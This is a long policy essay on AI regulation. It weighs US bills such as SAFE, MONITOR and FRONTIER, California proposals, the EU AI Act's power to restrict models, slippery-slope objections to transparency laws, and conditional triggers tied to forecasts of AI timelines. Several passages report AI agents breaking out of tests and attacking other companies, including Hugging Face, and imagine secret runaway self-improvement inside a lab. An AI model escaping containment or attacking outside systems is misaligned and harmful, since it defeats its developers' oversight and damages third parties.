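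When a regulator falls behind on reviews, a power to block releases works differently from a requirement that companies get approval first. Suppose companies submit 30 models a year, each review takes one team four weeks, and the regulator has two teams, so it can review 26 models. If companies need approval, they have to wait to release the other four, but if they may release unless the regulator objects, those four reach the public without a review.

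Whether an approval rule is worth the delay also depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it is decades away, the rule could delay hundreds of useful models before it stopped a dangerous one. If it is two years away, even four unreviewed models in a year might be too many. FRONTIER's lighter rules would leave less to regret in the first case, and SAFE's would offer more protection in the second.

### SAFE's eighteen-month wait

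SAFE would give the Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this the bill's biggest problem. The sponsors were still asking for comments in December, and bills the current Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027. Even if the next Congress passed SAFE and the President signed it that same day, those measures would not start until July 2028.

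If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, the emergency power would be nearly all the AI law in force. The Secretary could halt a model but would have no government evaluators inside the companies to show that it was dangerous. The evidence would have to come from the companies, voluntary testing or victims, as it did in the summer of 2026.

The delay makes more sense if powerful AI is far off. A new regulator has to hire specialists, write standards and learn how to test models without leaking confidential information, and a rushed standard could do a lot of damage. But a rule requiring companies to admit evaluators could start before the standards were finished, because evaluators can observe tests and read logs before a pass mark is set. Anthropic and OpenAI had already admitted outside evaluators by November.

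### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

A separate Senate negotiation could produce a narrower law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the terms, which Reuters reported in September. Majority leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty of care that would require companies to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under these terms, the government could block the release of certain models judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

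The court challenge protects against misuse, but it is slow. A company that won after three months would have lost most of its product's advantage over rivals. Judges could reduce the damage by hearing these cases within days, but they would then have trouble assessing disputed test results.

Cruz has described the talks as covering biological and nuclear threats. A law limited to those would not cover models that escape their developers' control and break into other systems. The draft would also override state AI laws, so it could block California's proposed shutdown power before the state enacts it. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts on testing, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests.

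On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it could make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. A federal law can have that effect if it overrides state powers without replacing them. Anthropic's June framework accepted that governments would eventually need a way to block or deter dangerous releases, so the company's general position was stronger than the bill Hashim describes.

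### Voluntary review and the White House accord

An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary federal review of new models before release. But Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing would "in effect" formalize the Trump administration's current approach. This implies that companies already treat the review as something close to approval.

Federal officials' objections may influence AI developers even without legal force. The federal government buys AI services, controls exports and can investigate companies, so a developer has a lot to lose by ignoring an objection. If officials ask for a three-week delay that would cost a company $100 million in sales, and the company fears that refusing would lose it a $500 million contract, it will probably wait. A start-up with no government contracts might go ahead.

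There is little evidence that this happens regularly. Hashim and colleagues do not name a release that officials stopped in this way. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's own standard, so that decision is not evidence of federal control. To settle the question, outsiders would need to know how many models officials reviewed, how often they objected and what the companies did next.

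Federal agencies publish little of this. Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that they face a lawsuit over the secrecy of their testing, and that the advocacy group Protect Democracy has criticized the testing framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith". A review that works as approval but leaves no public record is harder to correct than a licensing law, because a company cannot easily appeal informal pressure and the public cannot see whether officials let a dangerous model through.

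The accord of 29 September adds promises by six companies: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the six later agreed with the White House's Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

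A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, because the auditor has no deadline to finish. Illinois's audits start a year later, but state law specifies what auditors must check and requires the company to publish the result. The accord could still be useful if it trains auditors before the Illinois audits begin.

The accord contains no trigger and gives officials no new legal powers. If a company missed the deadline, the White House could criticize it or use some unrelated form of pressure. California's Attorney General might be able to sue a large developer for breaking its auditing promise if the developer had written that promise into the frontier AI framework it publishes under SB 53.

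### The European Commission's power to restrict a model

Only the European Union already has a power of this kind in force. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. Evaluators can request access to the model through its API, or to its source code.

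Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can then require a developer to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand that a developer reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The clause on withdrawing a model requires only that the measure meet the general test of being "necessary and appropriate", so the condition for the harshest measure is vaguer. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

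Before imposing a ban, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers adequate commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Developers can challenge its decisions in the EU courts. These rules set out how the power ends more clearly than the American proposals do.

It is better suited to dealing with a dangerous product than an emergency. Requests, dialogue and evaluation could take months, especially with such a small evaluation unit. Taking a model off the European market would also leave copies running elsewhere. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though Andrš argues it may still cover some models that companies only use internally. A company automating its own research in California might therefore be outside the Commission's reach at the stage that worries Kokotajlo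 most.

### Which powers would wait for a trigger

| Measure | Legal status in early December 2026 | What starts it | Standby power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California shutdown order | Recommended | An emergency | Yes |
| California cap on recursive self-improvement | Recommended | A decision by the state | Yes, if it requires a finding |
| California baseline standards and testing | Recommended | The law's start date | No |
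| SAFE emergency order | House discussion draft | A serious and immediate danger | Yes |
| SAFE standards and release tests | House discussion draft | Eighteen months after enactment | No |
| MONITOR approval | Senate bill | Each release | No |
| FRONTIER suspension, July version | House bill, since revised | An imminent catastrophic risk | Yes |
| White House accord | Voluntary promises | Fixed dates | No |
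| EU power to restrict a model | In force | A finding that it is necessary and appropriate | Yes |

An order against one model is a modest standby power, which officials would have no reason to use until a model became dangerous enough. A cap on recursive self-improvement could change the rules for every frontier developer at once, so legislators would need to say much more clearly when officials may impose it.

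The Governor's summary says that "all AI companies" should follow California's baseline standards. That scope would answer Newsom's 2024 objection that smaller models can be dangerous, but it could also include a five-person start-up that builds a scheduling tool on another company's model. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2045 has good reason to oppose the baseline standards while accepting the shutdown power recommended alongside them.

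Congress could make SAFE's standards partly conditional while keeping the fixed date. The standards would take effect 18 months after enactment, or earlier if the testing center found that a model could carry out most AI research unaided. If the center made that finding in month six, companies would have to comply a year early, but a regulator that had planned to spend all 18 months drafting its first standard would have nothing to enforce. Congress would therefore also have to require a simple interim standard within the first few months.

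## The objection that transparency laws lead to licensing

Some opponents of SB 53 argued that legislators should reject it, even if they liked the paperwork it required, because a law requiring only paperwork would lead to laws requiring permission. According to Targeted News Service, Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require federal approval before each release of an advanced model, on 3 December 2026, about fourteen months after Newsom signed SB 53.

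### Who makes the objection

AI companies raised this objection while SB 53 was still before the legislature. Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that they opposed the bill as "the first step down an onerous slippery slope", although it was much milder than SB 1047. OpenAI made the same point by comparing the bill with the California Environmental Quality Act. That law looked like a simple requirement to check that new development would not harm the environment when Governor Ronald Reagan signed it in 1970, but it has since become a source of long lawsuits over housing. Albergotti also heard that the White House saw SB 53 as another reason for a federal block on state AI laws, though an administration that simply wanted one national rule would have said the same.

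Investors have mostly used arguments other than the risk of licensing in public. Andreessen Horowitz may have feared what would follow the RAISE Act, but the advertisements against the bill warned of immediate harm to start-ups.

Free-market institutes have written the fullest versions of this objection, usually against federal review of models. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, a commentary for the James Madison Institute, warns that government checkpoints expand if nobody restrains them. Other free-market institutes have welcomed California's approach. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment. Bailey, at the American Enterprise Institute, supports mandated transparency as a starting point, whereas the objectors worry that licensing would follow.

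### The argument in steps

1. A transparency law gives the state an agency that deals with AI, a legal definition of the companies it covers, and a constituency that wants more regulation.
2. Once these exist, stronger rules cost less to write and enforce, so legislators are more likely to pass them and eventually to require licenses.
3. Licensing would do serious harm.
4. The added risk of that harm outweighs the good that the transparency law does by itself.
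5. Legislators should therefore refuse the transparency law.

The conclusion depends on the fourth step, which opponents usually leave out. A law that raised the chance of licensing from 10 to 11 percent could still be well worth passing.

The case that licensing does harm is reasonably strong. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that licenses reduce the number of companies in a market and make their products more alike, because every company has to meet the same requirements. Established companies may like that, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. Loesel worries that an administration that can withhold approval might begin by asking whether a model helps people build cyberweapons, and that a later one might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy.

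Third Way's *Check Before Launch* takes the other side, arguing that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Cars are a poor example because American manufacturers have certified their own vehicles to federal safety standards since the 1960s, without government approval of each model's safety. Emissions do need approval. This history suggests that a country can have binding safety standards for decades without moving on to licensing.

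How much this objection should worry someone depends on how likely they think powerful AI is to come soon. The earlier illustrative calculation can show this if we assume that licensing could only come about through the middle policy of disclosure and standby powers. For a person who thinks the chance is 5 percent, the expected loss is 5 from waiting, 3.9 from the middle policy and 29.5 from licensing. The middle policy lowers the expected loss by only 1.1 compared with waiting, but licensing would raise it by 25.6 compared with the middle policy. Waiting is therefore better for this person if the middle policy has even a 5 percent chance of leading to licensing. At Erdil's 20 percent, that chance would have to exceed about 57 percent. At Kokotajlo's 55 percent, licensing itself is better than waiting, so the objection gives him no reason to refuse the middle policy.

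### Volokh's mechanisms

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) tried to replace the metaphor with specific causes. He defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision you might like materially raises the chance that other people will later make a decision you oppose. This can happen even when somebody could draw a sensible line between the two decisions, because other voters, legislators and judges may not draw it there.

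One law can lead to another by making it cheaper. In Volokh's example, a city considers putting cameras on street lamps. Twenty percent of voters want no cameras, 20 percent want simple cameras, and 60 percent want cameras with face recognition. Thirty percent of each group that wants cameras thinks they cost too much. If a proposal needs 55 percent to pass, face recognition fails at first with 42 percent. Simple cameras pass with 56 percent, because people who want face recognition vote for them too. Once the city has paid for the cameras, cost is no longer an objection, and face recognition passes with 60 percent. Nobody has changed their mind about surveillance, but the voters who wanted only simple cameras have helped bring about the result they liked least.

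Volokh would ask what information, tools, experience and legal power a first law gives the government. His main example is gun registration, which would let the police know whose homes to search if the government later banned guns. Registering AI developers in New York and Illinois gives the government much less new information, because there are so few frontier developers that anyone could list them from the news. The laws' definitions would be more useful for later licensing. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill's July version had duties much like SB 53's, including ones on transparency reports and critical safety incidents, and added independent verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. Bommasani and colleagues, who recommended transparency, also warned that early policy choices can create lasting path dependencies.

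But the expensive part of licensing is testing models, and a disclosure law does little to pay for that. Third Way puts the federal testing center's budget at $15 million, too little to assess models systematically. An office like New York's, which hired its first full-time employee in September 2026, would not make licensing much cheaper.

Volokh also describes an "enforcement need", where some people prefer no law to a weak one, but prefer a strict law to a weak one that companies ignore. This fits SB 53 well, because OpenAI has been accused of breaking its own framework and the accusations are hard to check, which is a natural argument for audits. Someone who opposed the original law could consistently accept that argument, but it leads to licensing only if audits also fail.

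A law can also change attitudes, because people tend to assume that an existing law has a good reason behind it. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest on complicated subjects where voters defer to experts, and AI is one of those. SB 53 rests on the principle that a company should tell the public about serious risks. Twenty years from now, people might have forgotten that and remember the law as establishing that the state decides how companies build AI. That principle would support licensing much more directly.

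Small steps can escape notice. The draft Great American AI Act gave developers 15 days to report an incident, and *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that FRONTIER, seven weeks later, gave them 72 hours. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while FRONTIER's is $1 million per violation per day, so a report filed 30 days late could cost up to $30 million instead of $1 million. Few voters will hear of either change, but the industry's lobbyists will, and a political group with more than $100 million is well placed to publicize them.

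New laws can also shift political power, since they create groups that benefit from expanding them. California's SB 813 will certify organizations to verify AI safety, but companies do not have to hire one. The certified organizations will have an interest in a law that requires companies to hire them. This seems the most likely way for an audit industry to start lobbying for more auditing, although auditors might oppose a license that government staff issued without using them.

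Finally, a victory creates momentum, because legislators who are unsure of a movement's strength judge it by whether it wins. Volokh thinks opponents can reasonably resist modest proposals from groups that openly want more. SB 53's supporters fit that description. In November 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called the law "a good first step" but said it lacked verification, standards, flexibility and an emergency response. In September 2026, ARI joined other groups in asking the Senate for binding standards set by the government (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Encode AI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security Project Action, the three organizations that had sponsored SB 1047, also signed the request.

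That last fact also weakens the objection. Those groups wanted strict rules before there was a transparency law, so SB 53 did not create their support for such rules.

### What followed SB 53, and what came before

The sequence of events seems to support the objection. Within a year of signing SB 53, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. In November 2026 his administration recommended mandatory standards, and MONITOR followed two weeks later. Hashim and colleagues call MONITOR "a full-on licensing regime".

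But people had been proposing stricter rules for years before SB 53 became law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an independent licensing body in September 2023, and SB 1047 reached Newsom a year before SB 53 did. In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office* (U.S. Senate, 2024). Hawley and Blumenthal unveiled a bill for mandatory government testing before release at about the time Newsom signed SB 53 (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*), so they could not have been reacting to how the state law worked. California legislators had also introduced both auditing bills early in 2025, before SB 53 contained any disclosure duties.

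The politics changed in the summer of 2026. In *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*, Kuang (2026) attributes the governor's change of mind to public alarm after AI agents broke out of tests and attacked other companies. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could "kill all humans", and several industry leaders had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders that month for a vote on their bill.

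### If Newsom had vetoed SB 53

If Newsom had vetoed SB 53, as he had SB 1047, OpenAI's agents would still have attacked Hugging Face. The public would probably have learned of it in much the same way, because SB 53 did not require the attack to be reported. Newsom would have faced the same alarm. He asked his agencies how to verify the frameworks that SB 53 requires and how to widen its definition of an incident. Without the law, he would have needed another starting point, and he could have used the kill switch from SB 1047.

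SB 53 probably influenced what California's next proposals looked like more than whether there were any. It made independent checks on companies' frameworks easy to demand, because the frameworks already existed. There is much less reason to think it made MONITOR more likely.

Recent federal policy is a rough test of whether rejecting transparency laws prevents licensing. Hours after taking office in January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order that had made frontier developers share safety test results with the government. In June 2026 he signed an order for voluntary testing that said it did not create a licensing system. But when Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic said it could not enforce this without shutting the models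 down, and they stayed offline for weeks. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after a government request.

Commentators across the political spectrum have called this licensing. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) describes "a licensing system in disguise". The Center for American Progress, on the left, calls it licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval.

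These two cases are the closest the United States has come to licensing AI models. They happened under a government that had scrapped its disclosure requirement, and they relied on powers Congress had created for other purposes. One example cannot prove that a disclosure law would have prevented this, but it shows that rejecting such a law does not prevent moves toward licensing. Loesel links the change to Mythos's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

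### Disclosure laws with longer histories

American securities law is the best-known regulation based on disclosure. In 1911 Kansas became the first state to let officials block the sale of shares they thought unfair or unsound, and many others followed. Congress instead required disclosure in the Securities Act of 1933. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a detailed statement about its business and finances, with accounts certified by an independent accountant. The statement takes effect automatically after 20 days unless the regulator intervenes. The regulator can stop a sale if the statement is misleading, but not because it thinks the investment is bad. The Act also makes it a crime to tell buyers that the government has approved the shares.

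These requirements have grown a great deal. After the accounting fraud at Enron, Congress in 2002 made executives certify their companies' accounts, made managers assess their internal controls, and created a board to inspect auditors. Most companies also wait until the regulator's staff have no more questions before selling shares, which gives the staff some of the power of a gatekeeper. But in more than 90 years the federal government has not started judging whether ordinary shares are a good investment. State approval has become less common. In 1980 Massachusetts barred the public from buying Apple's first shares because officials thought them too risky. In 1996 Congress ended the states' power to do this for nationally traded shares.

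The Toxics Release Inventory is a closer parallel, because it concerns physical danger and followed a disaster. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress created the inventory, which required American factories to report each year how much of each listed chemical they released but did not limit the amounts. Shortly before the first figures became public, Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 percent. Total reported releases had fallen by more than 40 percent by the late 1990s, though some of that drop may reflect changes in how factories measured them.

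The inventory also grew. The EPA nearly doubled its list of chemicals in 1994 and added power plants and mines in 1997. No factory has ever needed approval under the inventory. But in 1990, a year after the first national figures appeared, Congress required technology standards for 189 hazardous air pollutants and operating permits for large polluters. The figures showed factories releasing more than two billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, which helped the bill's supporters. Congress had already been trying to revise the Clean Air Act for most of the 1980s, though, and the 1990 law dealt with much else, including acid rain. The inventory probably contributed to the stricter law without being its main cause.

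China is the clearest example in AI of registration becoming licensing. Loesel recounts that China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended registration to public generative AI services in 2023. Regulators then withheld approval until a model satisfied them about its politics as well as its safety. The Chinese government wanted that control anyway, and companies there cannot rely on independent courts to stop it. But the method is still a useful warning, since officials turned a register into a license by refusing to complete registrations. New York's AI office has no express power to reject a complete statement. The legislature could rule out rejection altogether by making each filing take effect on receipt, much as filings under the 1933 Act take effect after 20 days.

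Courts expanded CEQA, the law OpenAI used as a comparison. In 1972 the California Supreme Court applied it to private projects that need a government permit, including ordinary housing. Opponents of a building can sue under CEQA, and many do. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so it is unlikely to expand in the same way unless legislators let private people sue.

### When the slope is learning

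Evidence from a transparency law can justify stronger rules. Brookings describes SB 53 as a way to begin with transparency and build evidence. Someone who opposes licensing because the danger seems small should want to know if it is large. If company reports showed that models were escaping control every week, it would be reasonable for support for stricter rules to grow.

This reply works only if evidence is what changes people's minds. Lower costs, momentum and a new lobby can all produce stricter laws even if the reports are reassuring. Supporters may also ask for more regulation whatever happens, crediting the transparency law if nothing goes wrong by 2030 and calling it too weak if something does. The legislature could guard against this by stating in advance what result would count against stronger rules, such as three years in which independent testers found no model able to give a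 novice real help with a weapon.

### Refusing the first step

Volokh accepts that blocking a modest law can make a harsh one more likely if it angers a public that wants something done. In the illustrative figures, a 5 percent risk of sliding into licensing was enough to justify refusal for someone who gives powerful AI a 5 percent chance of coming soon. If refusing also carries a 10 percent chance of licensing, because a disaster might happen while the country has no rules, then refusal has an expected loss of 7.45. The middle policy is then better unless it has more than about a 14 percent chance of leading to licensing. The objectors would therefore have to show that the law makes licensing more likely than it would otherwise be.

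Rules written after a disaster are not always harsh; the United States responded to Bhopal with a disclosure law. But a government with no information and no prepared response is more likely to use whatever power it has, as the Trump administration did with export controls.

### Narrow mandates

Legislators can limit what officials may do, which makes a transparency law less likely to lead to licensing. Officials have stayed within SB 53's limits so far. When critics wanted the Hugging Face attack reported, the Office of Emergency Services defended the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident rather than broadening it. New York's office has more discretion, because it can add reporting requirements without a new law.

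Londoño dislikes approval systems but still asks Congress for a statute that covers only significant risks, makes officials publish their reasons and lets companies appeal. Under a written law, a company can at least argue that officials have gone beyond it, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

A narrow law binds officials, but legislators can widen it. Volokh's strongest remedy is a constitutional right that would block the feared second step, which would make the first step safer to accept. Federal preemption would similarly stop states from adding licenses to their disclosure laws, but Congress could still add its own. Volokh also suggests bargains in which each side gives something up, so that neither gains momentum. The draft Great American AI Act was such a bargain.

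### How sunset clauses fail

Frazier, in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, recommends sunset clauses, which make AI laws expire unless legislators renew them, because old rules tend to outlive their purpose. He also recommends "sunrise" clauses, which would suit an office with one full-time employee because they keep a law from taking effect until its agency can enforce it.

Frazier admits that sunset clauses often disappoint. Legislators may win over opponents by promising an honest review that never happens, and a temporary law becomes permanent. For example, 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. If the criteria for renewal are vague, companies cannot tell whether to invest in complying.

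Useful laws sometimes expire by accident. The federal program that protected high-risk chemical plants from terrorists expired in July 2023, days after the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, because one senator objected to passing the extension quickly. An AI law could lapse the same way in the year it was most needed, which is a serious risk for anyone who expects powerful AI soon.

Which part of the law expires also matters. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Ball proposed a federal law that would bar states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years, while its other provisions would be permanent. The protection against more regulation would therefore end first.

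Even a sunset clause that worked would do little to keep transparency laws from leading to licensing. If SB 53 had included a three-year limit, it would still be in force today, and the proposals of late 2026 would have come on the same dates. Expiry would remove the duty to publish, but the definitions would remain in other states' laws, and auditors and advocates could still ask for the next bill.

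## Does a conditional law settle the timeline dispute or postpone it?

Legislators who write a conditional law hope that an event will end the argument over timelines, whereas with a sunset clause they agree to repeat it on a fixed date.

A conditional law settles the timeline dispute if people with different forecasts support it now and would respond the same way once its condition is met. It postpones the dispute if they would disagree again about where to set the threshold, whether a model has reached it, or what to do when one does.

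Disclosure duties nearly settle the dispute because they apply from the start and leave no later decision to dispute. Standby powers settle less of it, because a condition removes the disagreement about dates but leaves others, some of which are also about forecasts.

### What a condition removes

A forecast about AI covers when a capability will arrive and what will happen after that. Suppose a law lets officials cap automated AI research once AI can do most of that research unaided. Kokotajlo expects this around 2027 and Erdil much later, but neither has to persuade the other about the date, because officials can't impose the cap until the capability exists.

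Kokotajlo and Erdil could still disagree about what comes next. Suppose that, once AI can do the research, Kokotajlo sees a 60 percent chance of runaway progress and Erdil a 20 percent chance. If runaway progress would do society 100 units of harm and the cap would prevent it, Kokotajlo would accept a cap that did up to 60 units of harm itself, and Erdil one that did up to 20. Both would impose a cap that did 10 units of harm, and the law would have settled their dispute. Only Kokotajlo would impose one that did 40. Less harmful responses can therefore be acceptable under a wider range of forecasts.

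### How high to set the threshold, and how long to prepare

Officials need time to respond before a model becomes dangerous, so the law's threshold has to be lower than the danger level. How much lower depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose ability could be measured on a single scale and a response took six months. If ability doubles every year, officials can wait until a model reaches about 71 percent of the danger level. If it doubles every two months, they must act at 12.5 percent. The lower threshold would cover many more harmless models, and the people paying for those false alarms would object. The timeline dispute would therefore continue as a dispute about how fast AI improves.

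Preparation brings the two thresholds closer together. If companies had tested their shutdown procedures and officials could respond in one month, the thresholds would be about 94 and 71 percent of the danger level. The slower forecaster's threshold would be only a third higher than the other, compared with nearly six times higher before. Spending on preparation therefore makes it easier to agree on a trigger and speeds up the response.

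Legislators may still refuse to fund the preparation a conditional law needs. They disagree partly about cost and partly about forecasts, since preparation looks wasteful to anyone who expects decades of warning. The US government, for example, never built the system needed to run its 1980 gasoline rationing plan, although Congress had let the plan take effect.

### Who decides

Choosing who decides whether a law's trigger has been met is mostly a matter of trust. Bullock admits that he cannot promise officials will never abuse new powers, or that everyone will agree when AI has become advanced enough to regulate.

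The usual answer to this worry is an independent commission, but that has become harder to create at the federal level. A reader of Bullock's article noted that on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the President can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) reports that President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Someone who agreed with all his forecasts but had voted against him would probably want someone else to judge.

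The companies are not neutral either. Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) quotes Amodei conceding that although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Joe Lonsdale, who has invested in Anthropic, warns that the safety rules it and OpenAI favor could create an oligopoly with too much influence over policy (Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026)). His objection does not depend on when powerful AI arrives.

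A conditional law doesn't avoid the problem by leaving open who decides whether its trigger has been met, because an administration can still act under other laws, as Trump's did when it restricted Anthropic's models. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now call his ad hoc interventions worse than anything Biden proposed.

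### When the evidence is ambiguous

Under a conditional law, disagreements about forecasts resurface most clearly when the evidence is weak. Suppose two legislators agree that officials should act once the chance of serious danger within a year passes 30 percent. One starts at 20 percent and the other at 3 percent. Then an incident occurs that both consider three times as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. The first legislator's estimate rises to about 43 percent and the second's to about 8 percent. They agree on the rule and on the strength of the evidence, but only the first thinks officials should act. Evidence a hundred times as likely if the danger is real would raise their estimates to about 96 and 76 percent, and both would then think officials should act.

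People also disagree about how strong a piece of evidence is. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow AI development: the attack on Hugging Face, and the fact that AI systems had begun to improve their successors. Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, an Oxford student, think the same attack shows the limits of current AI. In their view, the models continued a task because they could not reconsider whether it still made sense. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, still accepts that such systems are risky, so he and Amodei might support some of the same rules, but they would probably not agree on a trigger that officials pull when AI "goes rogue".

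Capability tests have a similar problem, because the two sides can interpret the same result differently. Kokotajlo, Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors wrote in Asterisk that AI could match or beat experts on the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor thought even this would not show that AI could replace people at the jobs the benchmarks imitate. They give more weight to long, open-ended tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. Kokotajlo's group gives such failures less weight because it expects AI to enter, within two to ten years, a loop of self-improvement that will make today's limits irrelevant (AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*).

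A trigger based on ordinary benchmarks could look like a false alarm to Narayanan and Kapoor, and one based on open-ended research could come too late for Kokotajlo. In 2025 both sides said they were working together on measurements that would distinguish between the futures they predict. If they succeed, a law that used those measurements would be more likely to settle the dispute than one that used a test chosen by either side alone.

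### What follows the trigger

People who agree that the condition holds may still disagree about how to respond, and their forecasts matter much less to that disagreement. Christiano and Amodei both think very powerful AI could arrive soon. Christiano wants frontier developers to pause until their safety work catches up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes testing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on self-improvement and a slower pace overall.

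AI safety advocates also split over whether the draft Great American AI Act was good enough. The act would have required disclosure and audits in return for weaker state powers. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, which reported the split, called the bill the best and most serious so far. Many of these advocates have short timelines, but they disagreed about how much to give up for a modest law and whether a stronger one was politically possible.

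Others disagree about how to make AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that the best way to guarantee safety is to make companies liable for what they build. Former President Obama replied that the country does not treat airlines, drug companies or food companies that way. Johnson (2026) reports both positions in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*. Liability may work well for harms that a company can pay for, but a lawsuit after a catastrophe would come too late.

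### Four thought experiments

Each case below starts from the current state disclosure laws. The version with standby powers adds a government office that tests models and an emergency order to halt a dangerous one, roughly as legislators proposed in November.

If transformative AI arrived by December 2027, disclosure alone would give officials about four more quarterly summaries from each large company, along with reports on the models it released. Illinois's audits would not have begun. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, says the time between model generations is "measured in weeks", so a company could go through several generations between two summaries. The laws might help officials realize sooner what was happening, but officials could do little more than ask companies to stop. An emergency power would help only if legislators passed it early in 2027 and gave evaluators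 access immediately. By autumn the evidence might have persuaded Erdil, but he and Kokotajlo would have very little time to act on their agreement.

If powerful AI arrived in 2040, each company would have filed about 56 quarterly summaries by then, enough to reveal trends if officials kept the definitions up to date and somebody read them. Forecasters would have had 14 years to correct their estimates, so most of the timeline dispute would have disappeared. But the long wait would give officials more time to misuse the standby powers. If the chance of misuse were 3 percent each year, the chance of at least one misuse in 14 years would be about 35 percent. The testing office might also lose its budget or its best staff. Regular public decisions, like British regulators' votes on banks' capital buffer, would help keep the powers ready.

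The third case is a jump inside one company that outsiders cannot see. Suppose a company's AI agents produce ten years' worth of progress in six months, as Kokotajlo fears, and the company uses the new models only for its own research. It would owe no transparency report because it has released nothing. Its confidential summary might be due three months later, after about five years' worth of progress, and would have to cover only the catastrophic risks the company had assessed. An emergency power would add almost nothing, since officials cannot make a finding about a model they have never heard of, so the only warning might come from an employee.

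The two camps agree most on this case. In Asterisk, both agreed that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and perhaps catastrophic, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research can speed up so much without feedback from the outside world. They have also said that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. Such an event would therefore do much to settle the dispute about forecasts, if outsiders knew of it. A law could require companies to admit independent evaluators, who would have to tell a regulator when research suddenly accelerates. The remaining argument would be about trade secrets and national security. Kokotajlo would go further. On a Lawfare podcast, he discussed a plan in which the United States and China become extremely open about AI research to prevent a race between them.

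Finally, suppose there is a decade of ambiguous warnings. Every year some models break into outside systems, nobody dies, and experts disagree about what it means. If each year's events are one and a half times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, the legislator who started at 20 percent would pass 30 percent after two years, and the one who started at 3 percent after seven. This assumes that the warnings are independent and that a year without a disaster does not count as evidence against the danger. If it does count, the second legislator might never pass 30 percent.

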